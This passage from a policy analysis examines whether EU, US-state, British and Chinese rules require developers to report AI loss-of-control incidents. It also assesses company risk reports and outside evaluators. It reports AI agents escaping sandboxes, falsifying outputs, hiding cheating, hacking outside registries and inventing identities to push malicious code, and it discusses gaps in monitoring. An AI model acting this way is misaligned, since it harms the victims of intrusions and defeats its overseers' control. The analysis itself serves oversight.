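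The missing date matters as much as the conflict. The agents used the wiki in the spring, OpenAI's leaders knew weeks before the company said anything, and OpenAI publicly confirmed the incident on 5 September. The Code's deadlines applied only if the wiki takeover was a serious incident, in which case a report filed in September could have been well past them. The Next Web leans towards the view that it was not a serious incident, because nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm.

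By 18 September, OpenAI had not filed a formal report on the third incident, in which its agents targeted the software registry RubyGems in May. Independent security researchers made the incident public on 11 September. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. It said it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had looked for flaws to exploit.

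Euractiv infers from this record that OpenAI may read "serious incident" fairly narrowly. The inference is reasonable, but it does not show that OpenAI broke the law, because a definition based on harm allows any company to read the term narrowly. The RubyGems case is more troubling for an official, because a company that believes its agents did little harm has less to report, and the AI Office then has no report to check that belief against.

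### Information requests and investigations

Companies have had a duty to report serious incidents since August 2025, but the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect only after the July disclosures. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Next Web reports that companies can also be fined for supplying incomplete information, which makes a formal request harder to ignore than an informal one.

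OpenAI and Anthropic had given the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' reporting as summarised by Constantin. This is the clearest sign so far that the Office does not regard a company's own choice of documents as enough. Early contact was still useful, because officials who already had some documents could more easily see what was missing.

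The Commission's public account is more general. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. They covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. One question was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape. She named no company in a speech on the subject five days later. A request may therefore be part of a general check on the industry rather than a sign that the Office suspects the recipient of a breach.

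Euronews nevertheless reported on 14 October that the EU "is investigating" both companies. That is fair in the everyday sense that officials are trying to find out what happened, but it does not establish that the Commission has opened formal proceedings. In January 2026, the Commission did open a formal investigation of the social network X over its Grok tool, but under a different law, the Digital Services Act (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission as questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents.

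A request for information obliges a company to answer, but it is not a finding that the company should have filed a report. The AI Office could receive full answers about the summer's incidents without saying publicly whether Article 55 applied to them. The next developer with an unreleased model would then be just as unsure whether it applies.

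## Whether US, British or Chinese rules require a report

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including unreleased research models, so it avoids the dispute among lawyers in Europe over whether unreleased models are covered. But it limits which events a developer has to report. Three of the four kinds require an injury, a death or a catastrophe, and the fourth has so many conditions that a company can nearly always find one that is in doubt.

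### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Counsel Stack, a legal research site, reproduces the statute's definitions. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
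- a frontier model's use of deception against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, under certain conditions.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

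The first and third kinds require only one injured person, but the injury must be physical. If a model's weights leak and nobody is hurt, the developer does not have to report the leak to California, whereas the EU's Code of Practice would require a report within five days. SB 53's chapter on employees defines the same term more broadly. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* reproduces that definition, which includes weight theft that damages property.

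The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes legislators made to answer the bill's opponents. One change narrowed the definition of some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm", which excluded near misses of those kinds before the bill passed.

### The fourth kind, phrase by phrase

The fourth kind is the only one that does not require harm, so it comes closest to an early-warning rule. To qualify as this kind, an event must meet all five parts of the definition.

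The model must use "deceptive techniques", which the statute does not define. Breaking a rule openly is presumably not enough. For example, an agent that exploits a software flaw to get onto the internet has defeated a control without necessarily deceiving anyone.

The deception must be "against the frontier developer", which excludes lies to customers, strangers and outside evaluators. The false identities that Claude Mythos 5 used on a software maintainer in July are therefore excluded.

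The deception's purpose must be "to subvert the controls or monitoring" of the developer. Because the wording describes an aim, a failed attempt plausibly counts, which is what an official looking for early warnings would want. Someone still has to determine what the deception was for. A readable chain of thought may be enough to establish that, but the purpose is harder to determine when the model writes little reasoning.

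The deception must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". "This behavior" most naturally means deceiving the developer to get round its controls, and METR also reads the exclusion as covering tests designed to elicit deception. Deception that surfaced in a test of some other ability, such as hacking or coding, would then fall outside the exclusion and could still count.

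Finally, the model must act "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This condition is the hardest to apply because the statute gives no baseline for the increase. If the baseline is what a developer already believed, one that expected its model to deceive could argue that another instance of deception did not increase the risk. Developers would then file the fewest reports about the least trustworthy models. The developer also makes the first judgement on whether the condition is met.

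### Three signals under the California test

Suppose an agent doing ordinary coding work for its developer deletes log entries so that a monitor will miss a forbidden login. This case fits the first four conditions well, but the fifth depends on what the agent was hiding. The developer could reasonably see no path to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage if the agent had borrowed a colleague's idle computing resources, but that position would be much harder to defend if it had been reading the model's own weights. Log tampering is therefore reportable in California only when the developer sees a serious enough risk of such harm.

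A contained escape usually is not reportable. If an agent leaves its sandbox through a software flaw and staff stop it on the next server, nobody has been injured and the agent may not have deceived anyone. The escape could become reportable if the agent disguised itself as a routine process to get past a monitor. The fifth condition would also be easier to meet in that case, because evading the developer's control is one of the three behaviours in the definition of catastrophic risk. The developer would still have to see a material risk of mass casualties or enormous losses.

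Whether deception seen only in a test must be reported depends on whether the test was designed to elicit it. Apollo Research designed its settings for GPT-6 Astra to elicit deception or sabotage, so the cases in which the model falsified data are excluded. The exclusion would not apply if the same behaviour appeared by accident in a coding test. The exclusion is reasonable because without it, a developer would have to consider a report each time its testers succeeded, and might run fewer such tests. But it also means that developers never have to send the state an incident report on the most systematic evidence of deception.

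### Did SB 53 cover the Hugging Face break-in?

Most commentators think California's law did not require a report. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gave two reasons: the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The first reason leaves out the fourth kind of incident in the law. The second applies the exclusion too broadly, because ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, not to elicit deception of OpenAI.

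There is therefore an argument that OpenAI had to report, but the argument against is stronger. In favor of reporting, OpenAI's agents falsified tool outputs and tried to delete evidence of cheating, and about 700 of them took part in a cyberattack that no human was overseeing. However, the agents were mostly trying to fool a grader, and a program that marks test answers is not obviously one of the developer's "controls or monitoring". The fakes that investigators found were also small and easy to spot. The statute seems to require that the deception itself demonstrate the increased risk, but this incident was alarming because of the hacking.

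Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script*, written for the Center for European Policy Analysis, that no breakout so far has clearly met the bar, and they are right to include the word "clearly" in this case.

Outsiders cannot find out whether OpenAI filed a report anyway, because state law exempts these filings from public-records requests. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities.

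State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED in July that he still considered it strong but did not regard the work as done. By September he was calling it a mistake that the law had not covered the OpenAI hack, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI had by then asked California to strengthen the law, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

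### What reaches the state, and when

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's emergency office, Cal OES, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The 15 days start when the developer discovers "the critical safety incident", so a company that knows the facts but has not recognised their significance can argue that they have not started. If OpenAI had concluded on 20 July that the break-in qualified as such an incident, its report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after it told the public.

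The report can be very short. The statute's reporting section, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to, whereas an EU signatory must provide regular updates and a root cause analysis. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review reports from the public.

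Officials are more likely to learn about early problems from developers' summaries of risk from internal use. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, requires a large developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates) to publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight. The developer must also regularly send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use.

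In principle, a summary sent in June could have described the message board that OpenAI's agents set up in May. In practice, there are several ways it could have been left out:

- The duty covers assessments, so an incident appears only if somebody considered it in one.
- The assessment concerns catastrophic risk, and a team that noticed agents swapping notes about missing files might have seen no connection.
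- The statute does not define "internal use", and a company could argue that training and capability tests are development instead.
- The state receives a summary, with no express right to the assessment behind it.

The law forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a defence for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The maximum penalty is $1 million, a tenth of the figure in an earlier version of the bill. OpenAI's leaders did not know about the message board on 7 July, so the defence would probably have covered a summary that omitted it.

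An earlier version would also have made developers publish their risk assessments for internal models. The final law keeps the summaries confidential, and even within the state government only staff with a specific need to know may see them. The law expressly lets Cal OES and the attorney general pass incident reports to the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but that provision does not mention the summaries. The officials who receive the summaries, the best early information in California, may therefore be unsure whether they can share them.

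The yearly report that Cal OES must send the legislature will give only anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Few companies train models this large, so Cal OES may find it hard to describe an incident without identifying the developer. If the first report lists no incidents, that could mean only that no company thought any event in 2026 fitted the definition.

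### New York and Illinois

Two more states, New York and Illinois, will start requiring reports on 1 January 2027. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copy California's four kinds of incident almost word for word. Some summaries still describe an older New York text. For example, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives New York a threshold of 100 people and a minimum of $100 million in computing costs. The final version has no minimum computing cost and uses California's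 threshold of more than 50 people.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives them | Cal OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
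| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Every three months, or as the developer specifies | Every three months, or as the office agrees | Every three months, or as the agency agrees |
| First public-sector report on incidents | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

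The event that starts the shorter deadline matters more than its length. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can begin when the developer learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot delay its report by postponing a formal conclusion. Neither law specifies whose knowledge counts as the developer's, so it is less clear when the 72 hours begin if the facts are scattered among several teams, as they were at OpenAI before the break-in.

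New York's new office has the most room to seek more information. It can adopt rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting requirements, including information after a critical safety incident. It can also share the internal-use summaries with other government bodies, a power that neither California nor Illinois grants expressly. If the office required large developers to report attempted log tampering, for example, New York could learn of signals that the act's definition does not cover. A developer might object that this rule went beyond the act, and so far such a rule is only a possibility.

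Illinois is the only one of the three to require an independent audit, every year from 2028. The auditor can see unredacted versions of a company's published documents and must assess its internal controls. The act ties the audit to the requirements of one section, which covers the company's framework and internal-use summaries. The duty to report incidents is in another section, so the text is narrower than Levi and colleagues' description of an audit of compliance with the act's obligations. Auditors would still have reason to examine how a company recognises incidents, because the framework must describe that. For instance, they could find that staff had closed an alert too early, even if the law did not require the company to report the alert.

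A future federal rule could also change where the reports go. Each state lets developers follow an equivalent federal standard instead, once the state has designated one. New York would still get a copy of every incident report, but the other two laws don't guarantee this.

### What general US law would catch

No US federal law requires AI developers in general to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not caused concrete harm (Merken and Scarcella, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Reuters, 2026). Bills pending in Congress would change this. For now, federal officials can learn of a warning signal through laws written for other purposes, each of which applies only to a particular kind of damage.

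Securities law, the fastest of these, requires a public company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material to investors. The disclosure covers the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the company's finances. If agents destroyed a listed company's customer records, the company might have to disclose this publicly within a week. The rule does not apply to private companies, and an agent that edited a log or briefly left its sandbox would seldom affect even a listed company's finances. The four days begin only after the company has judged the incident material, so a slow assessment can delay disclosure considerably.

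All 50 US states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain types of personal information, and some also require notice to a regulator. These notices could reveal an agent's intrusion even when its developer is unaware of it, because the breached company has its own duty to notify. But that company may not know whose agent it was, and Hugging Face did not know at first. Fischer and Presta say that most of the reported rogue attacks did not expose personal data, so they would not trigger these laws. Stolen source code or a stranger's login on a server may be a serious warning without being a reportable data breach.

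Consumer-protection law punishes misleading conduct but does not create a general duty to report. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that conceals known dangers or makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards. If staff watched an agent leave its sandbox and the developer then advertised that its agents could not do so, the commission might have a case, but it would first have to learn about the escape from somebody else. If the developer had made no public claim about its sandbox, the commission's case would be much weaker.

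According to Merken and Scarcella, the US Justice Department could argue that a company recklessly or knowingly allowed an AI system to commit a crime. But the main computer-crime statute requires proof that the attacker intentionally gained access without authorisation, and Fischer and Presta doubt that anyone meets that requirement when an AI agent acts by itself. The possibility of prosecution does not oblige a company to report what it knows, and may make its lawyers more cautious about disclosure.

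Companies have used this freedom over timing. Fischer and Presta say that after OpenAI discovered one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month before writing to the Australian government at a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

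### Britain

Britain appears to have no law requiring developers to report how their models behave. Officials rely on what the AI Security Institute learns through its voluntary agreements and on general rules about data and essential services.

Under the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, an organisation must notify the data regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. An agent that copied a customer database would normally trigger this duty, but hiding its reasoning or tampering with a test score would not.

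The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 also set a 72-hour limit. They require operators of essential services, such as energy and water companies, and some digital businesses, including cloud providers, to report incidents that have a significant or substantial impact on their services. A provider might have to report an outage if an agent took down a large cloud service, but it probably would not have to report anything if staff stopped the agent before customers noticed.

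The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the British government introduced in November 2025, would require earlier reports. As introduced, it covers incidents that are likely to have a significant impact as well as those that already have, and requires a first notice within 24 hours. It would also extend the rules to data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT systems. The bill is closer to an early-warning rule than anything in general US law, but the duty to report depends on the service a company provides, so it could exclude a frontier developer that rents its computing from someone else.

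### China

China regulates generative AI more closely than Britain or the US government does, but its main reporting duty concerns content. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop producing it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Providers must also report users who use a service for illegal activities. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover internal deployment or most testing.

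Two other Chinese texts address the wider danger, but neither appears to require a developer to tell officials that a model has deceived its overseers or escaped a sandbox. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks. The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, discusses loss of control but is only guidance.

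China's cyber-incident rules require much faster reporting than the American or British ones. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour to report an incident graded "relatively major" or worse, and most other network operators have had four. The definition includes incidents caused by software defects and human action as well as attacks, so an incident would not be exempt just because the intruder was the developer's own agent. But the incident must have done harm, so an agent that only probed a system would not reach the "relatively major" grade. Examples of that grade include leaks of more than a million people's personal data and direct losses above 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000, far below California's $1 billion).

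Another Chinese rule could give officials some evidence before any such harm occurs. Since September 2021, makers of network products in China have had two days to tell the industry ministry about a security flaw they discover in their own products. OpenAI told JFrog about a flaw in Artifactory on 6 July. If a Chinese company had made Artifactory, the ministry should have heard about the flaw by around 8 July, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. But the report would have described a flaw in a package store, and the company might not have known that an AI agent had found it.

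## What company reports and outside evaluators reveal

Developers publish some warning signals that no law requires them to report, but they also choose what to leave out of these disclosures. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased internal model it called Model 2. Under the EU's Code of Practice, Anthropic would have had to send the AI Office a report on Model 2 only when it put the model on the market.

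Most of these disclosures appear in one of two kinds of document. A system card accompanies a new model and mainly describes tests of it. A risk report argues that the danger from a company's models was acceptable on a certain date, and it can include models that the company never releases. Five questions help an official read either kind:

- Which models and dates does it cover? METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came out in May but assessed the companies only from 16 February to 16 March. OpenAI's agents posted their first message to one another on 12 May, eight weeks after that period ended.
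- Does it cover internal use, including training runs and tests? OpenAI's early signals came from both.
- How did the company find its incidents? A count of three may mean that only three happened, or that nobody searched the right records.
- What did the company remove, and has anyone outside read the full version?
- Does it give monitoring coverage as a number and, if so, as a percentage of what?

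### Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, describes the situation as of 15 July. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

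The report does well on the first two questions. The misalignment section covers Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, which Anthropic rated slightly more capable overall, and an appendix describes the monitoring of internal use, training and tests. But the cut-off date matters. When Anthropic published the report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of AISI's late-July test, in which Mythos 5 created fake identities, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

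The post also outlines Anthropic's argument, which lists eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, planting a back door for a later model or copying itself to computers outside the company. Anthropic's most important claim is that its models probably cannot undermine oversight in secret. Many of its later claims depend on this one, because Anthropic treats the lack of observed covert sabotage as evidence that little of it occurs.

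That reasoning works only if the monitors would have caught the sabotage. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably try more than once, that many attempts would happen where the company is watching, and that the company would notice at least one. Suppose monitoring covers half of the agents' work and catches half of the bad actions there. A single attempt then has a 25% chance of being caught, and the chance of catching at least one of ten independent attempts is 94%. But if all ten happen in a kind of work that nobody monitors, the chance is zero.

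Anthropic also used the report to disclose its own lapses. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several, including a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, and training that put grading pressure on models' chains of thought. The Next Web reported another lapse, in which filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons were off for eleven months of contractors' chats. Anthropic had not noticed this earlier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The filters have little to do with loss of control, but the lapse suggests that a safeguard can be off for a long time before its owner finds out. Outsiders had little chance of spotting any of these problems.

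### How Anthropic found its incidents

Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its own models missed an incident. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, but had missed a set from other tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August because it was gathering transcripts to share with METR, and it found a fourth incident, dating from January, in the missed set before METR had analysed the data.

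Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is much better evidence than the July count, but a search that begins with signs of internet access could miss an agent that tampered with Anthropic's own systems and never went online.

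### OpenAI's 99.9%

The system card OpenAI published when it released GPT-6 Astra in September covers only that model. In it, OpenAI says it monitors all use of Astra with tools, including during training and tests. This gives officials no assurance about research models that OpenAI never intends to release, such as the one behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI compared how often Astra and its predecessor misbehaved by replaying coding tasks from its own staff. The sample was large and came from real work, but it included only coding tasks. An official cannot assume that Astra's low rate of serious flags would hold in a hacking test, where the July agents misbehaved.

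An earlier OpenAI report, from March 2026, described how the company monitored its internal coding agents. The figures here come from *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, an informal review that miclchen wrote with an AI model's help. Less than 0.1% of internal coding traffic went unmonitored. Over five months and tens of millions of agent runs, about 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them during OpenAI's deliberate attempts to provoke misbehaviour. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserved for coherent scheming.

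The 99.9% coverage figure was for coding traffic. It did not include training runs, where agents started the message board two months later.

A monitor can also miss problems in the activity it covers. OpenAI's monitor had flagged every problem that employees reported independently, which is encouraging. But employees can report only what they notice, so this is weak evidence that the monitor catches subtle misbehaviour. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not confidently estimate how much the monitor missed in ordinary use.

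Outsiders can help fill that gap by attacking the monitor. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities.

### METR's review of the misalignment section

On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers Anthropic's August report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

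They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. This should worry officials more, because a "low" rating is not very informative if the methods would probably produce it whether the risk was low or moderate.

The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public knows the reviewers' conclusion but not the examples behind it. An official could ask Anthropic for them.

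The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report, so they could judge only Anthropic's description of its monitoring. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after the company's feedback and kept all its conclusions. Anthropic does not appear to have answered the criticisms in public.

Agreement based on limited capability may not last long as new models arrive, and limited capability was METR's main reason for thinking the July models safe. On 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

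### The public and private versions

Anthropic's private report also differed from the public one on how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic uses a doubling of its rate of progress as a warning threshold. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its work considerably, but less than twofold. It was less certain in the private report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below two, and it added that it "seems plausible" the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators.

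A reader of the public version could easily have thought that the threshold was still some way off. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February edition, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low.

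METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public to take METR's conclusions largely on trust. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The AI Office, which can demand information from companies, could use that table to decide what to request.

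### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators see little of what a company does with the model they test. METR published the summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. On the same day, agents at OpenAI gained administrator access to the company's package store. Some of the agents that later attacked Hugging Face ran on Sol, but an outside test of Sol could not have revealed what was happening on OpenAI's servers.

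Both companies have since agreed to let evaluators work more closely with them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Sizov's Ukrainian-language *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»* (2026) reports that six researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

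The table sets these terms beside those of METR's two recent studies of Anthropic.

| Arrangement | Access | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of the misalignment section, 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto the review or redact any part; redacted nothing |
| METR's assessment of research speed, 5 November | Eleven weeks at Anthropic, about 15 interviews, internal data | Could redact anything non-public; removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
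| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, announced in October | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | No veto; can require redactions in narrow categories |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors, announced in November | Within a scope agreed with each assessor | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic had the most power over the October review but removed nothing from it, probably because a review based on one document contained few secrets. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of openness unless the reader also knows how much the evaluators saw.

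Anthropic's new terms look stronger than OpenAI's. METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, while OpenAI's assessors each work within an agreed scope. That scope can exclude a lot. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, outsiders could not examine how OpenAI's staff had handled the early alerts. OpenAI can also request a delay, which matters more for a warning signal than for most research because a warning becomes less useful over time. However, OpenAI has agreements with four organisations, which may notice different things, while Anthropic's other evaluators, such as SecureBio and Accenture, have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

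How much Anthropic redacts depends largely on how it interprets the categories of information it can remove. Sizov's examples are customer data, legally privileged material and information about the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. But if Anthropic counts evidence about research speed as information about model design, METR's next assessment could lose as much to redaction as the last one did.

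Some critics think the arrangement achieves very little. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Its finances look more independent. METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no payment for the assessment of research speed, and in August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months.

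The worry about staffing seems fair. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people did the eleven-week assessment, while Anthropic's search for incidents covered 481 million transcripts. Gyges is also right about authority. Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, while a bank cannot remove its examiners. METR could at least tell the public if it lost access, and officials would then know to look more closely.

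None of this guarantees that findings reach a regulator directly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September that embedded evaluators would "report incidents", but as Gyges quotes him, he did not say to whom. Officials may therefore have to wait until the findings are published. The EU is a partial exception, because companies that signed the Code must include any available reports from outside evaluators when they report to the AI Office on a released model.

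### The UK test of Mythos 5

AISI learned of Mythos 5's behaviour in July because it was running the agents itself. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Within minutes, the team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity and soon found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub. AISI then reviewed all 122 runs of the test and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

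AISI used the network alert, the agents' transcripts and the traces they had left on GitHub to establish that the agent had researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and used them to press for approval. But AISI wrote in August that it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

Even a government body that sets up a test and keeps the transcripts can overlook a signal for days. The agents had been acting outside AISI's test since 25 July, but AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The alert came from general security monitoring that happened to detect an agent using Tor. Without that, AISI might have taken longer to notice. It is now checking past tests for similar behaviour that it may have missed.

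AISI notified GitHub, contacted other affected parties and published its account on 4 August, a week after the alert. OpenAI's public disclosure came more than three weeks after its June alert, and by then its agents had broken into another company.

AISI and Anthropic did not publish their separate analyses until 23 October, 87 days after the alert. AISI replayed the scenario in simulation and found that Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person. This is evidence against the idea that the model attacked only because it thought nobody would get hurt. It also fits the finding by Järviniemi and colleagues, mentioned earlier, that the model often attacked even though it acknowledged, if asked, that the harm would be real.

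Anthropic called its model's behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. One explanation is better training, and the other is that newer models are more aware of being tested. AISI did find that newer Claude models more often said they were in a test. A regulator would want to know which explanation is right, because only better training would make the models safer in real use.

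Outsiders know about this disagreement because two organisations studied the same incident and both published their results. For most of the summer's other incidents, the developer held the transcripts and wrote the main account.

### US government testing before release

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that lets federal officials spend up to a month checking the most advanced AI systems for national security risks before companies release them, according to Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026) in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*. Officials have kept the rules of the related August framework private, so outsiders cannot tell exactly which tests the government runs.

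A review in the month before release would miss many early-warning signals because it comes after most of a model's training, which is when OpenAI's agents first began leaving one another messages. If the review applies only to public releases, it would also not cover models that a company never plans to release, such as Model 2 and OpenAI's research model.

Government reviews also address only part of the loss-of-control problem. National security testers mainly want to know whether a model could help someone attack a network or build a weapon. A high score on a hacking test would show that the model can break into a network, but not whether it would try to do so without permission or lie about it afterwards. Unless the government adds tests of how models respond to instructions and oversight, its reviews will mostly reveal dangerous capabilities.

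A capability test can still reveal misbehaviour. AISI was measuring hacking skill when Mythos 5 began inventing people. American testers could discover similar misbehaviour if they kept full transcripts and searched them for actions outside the task, including in runs where the model failed.

Safer tests may make such discoveries rarer. AISI had deliberately left internet access open, and Anthropic notes that this is no longer AISI's standard practice. The change protects strangers but also removes the real people a misbehaving agent might try to deceive. Testers can simulate those people, as AISI did in its replays, but must then judge whether a model that attacks a simulated person would also attack a real one.

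## What victims, researchers and users can see

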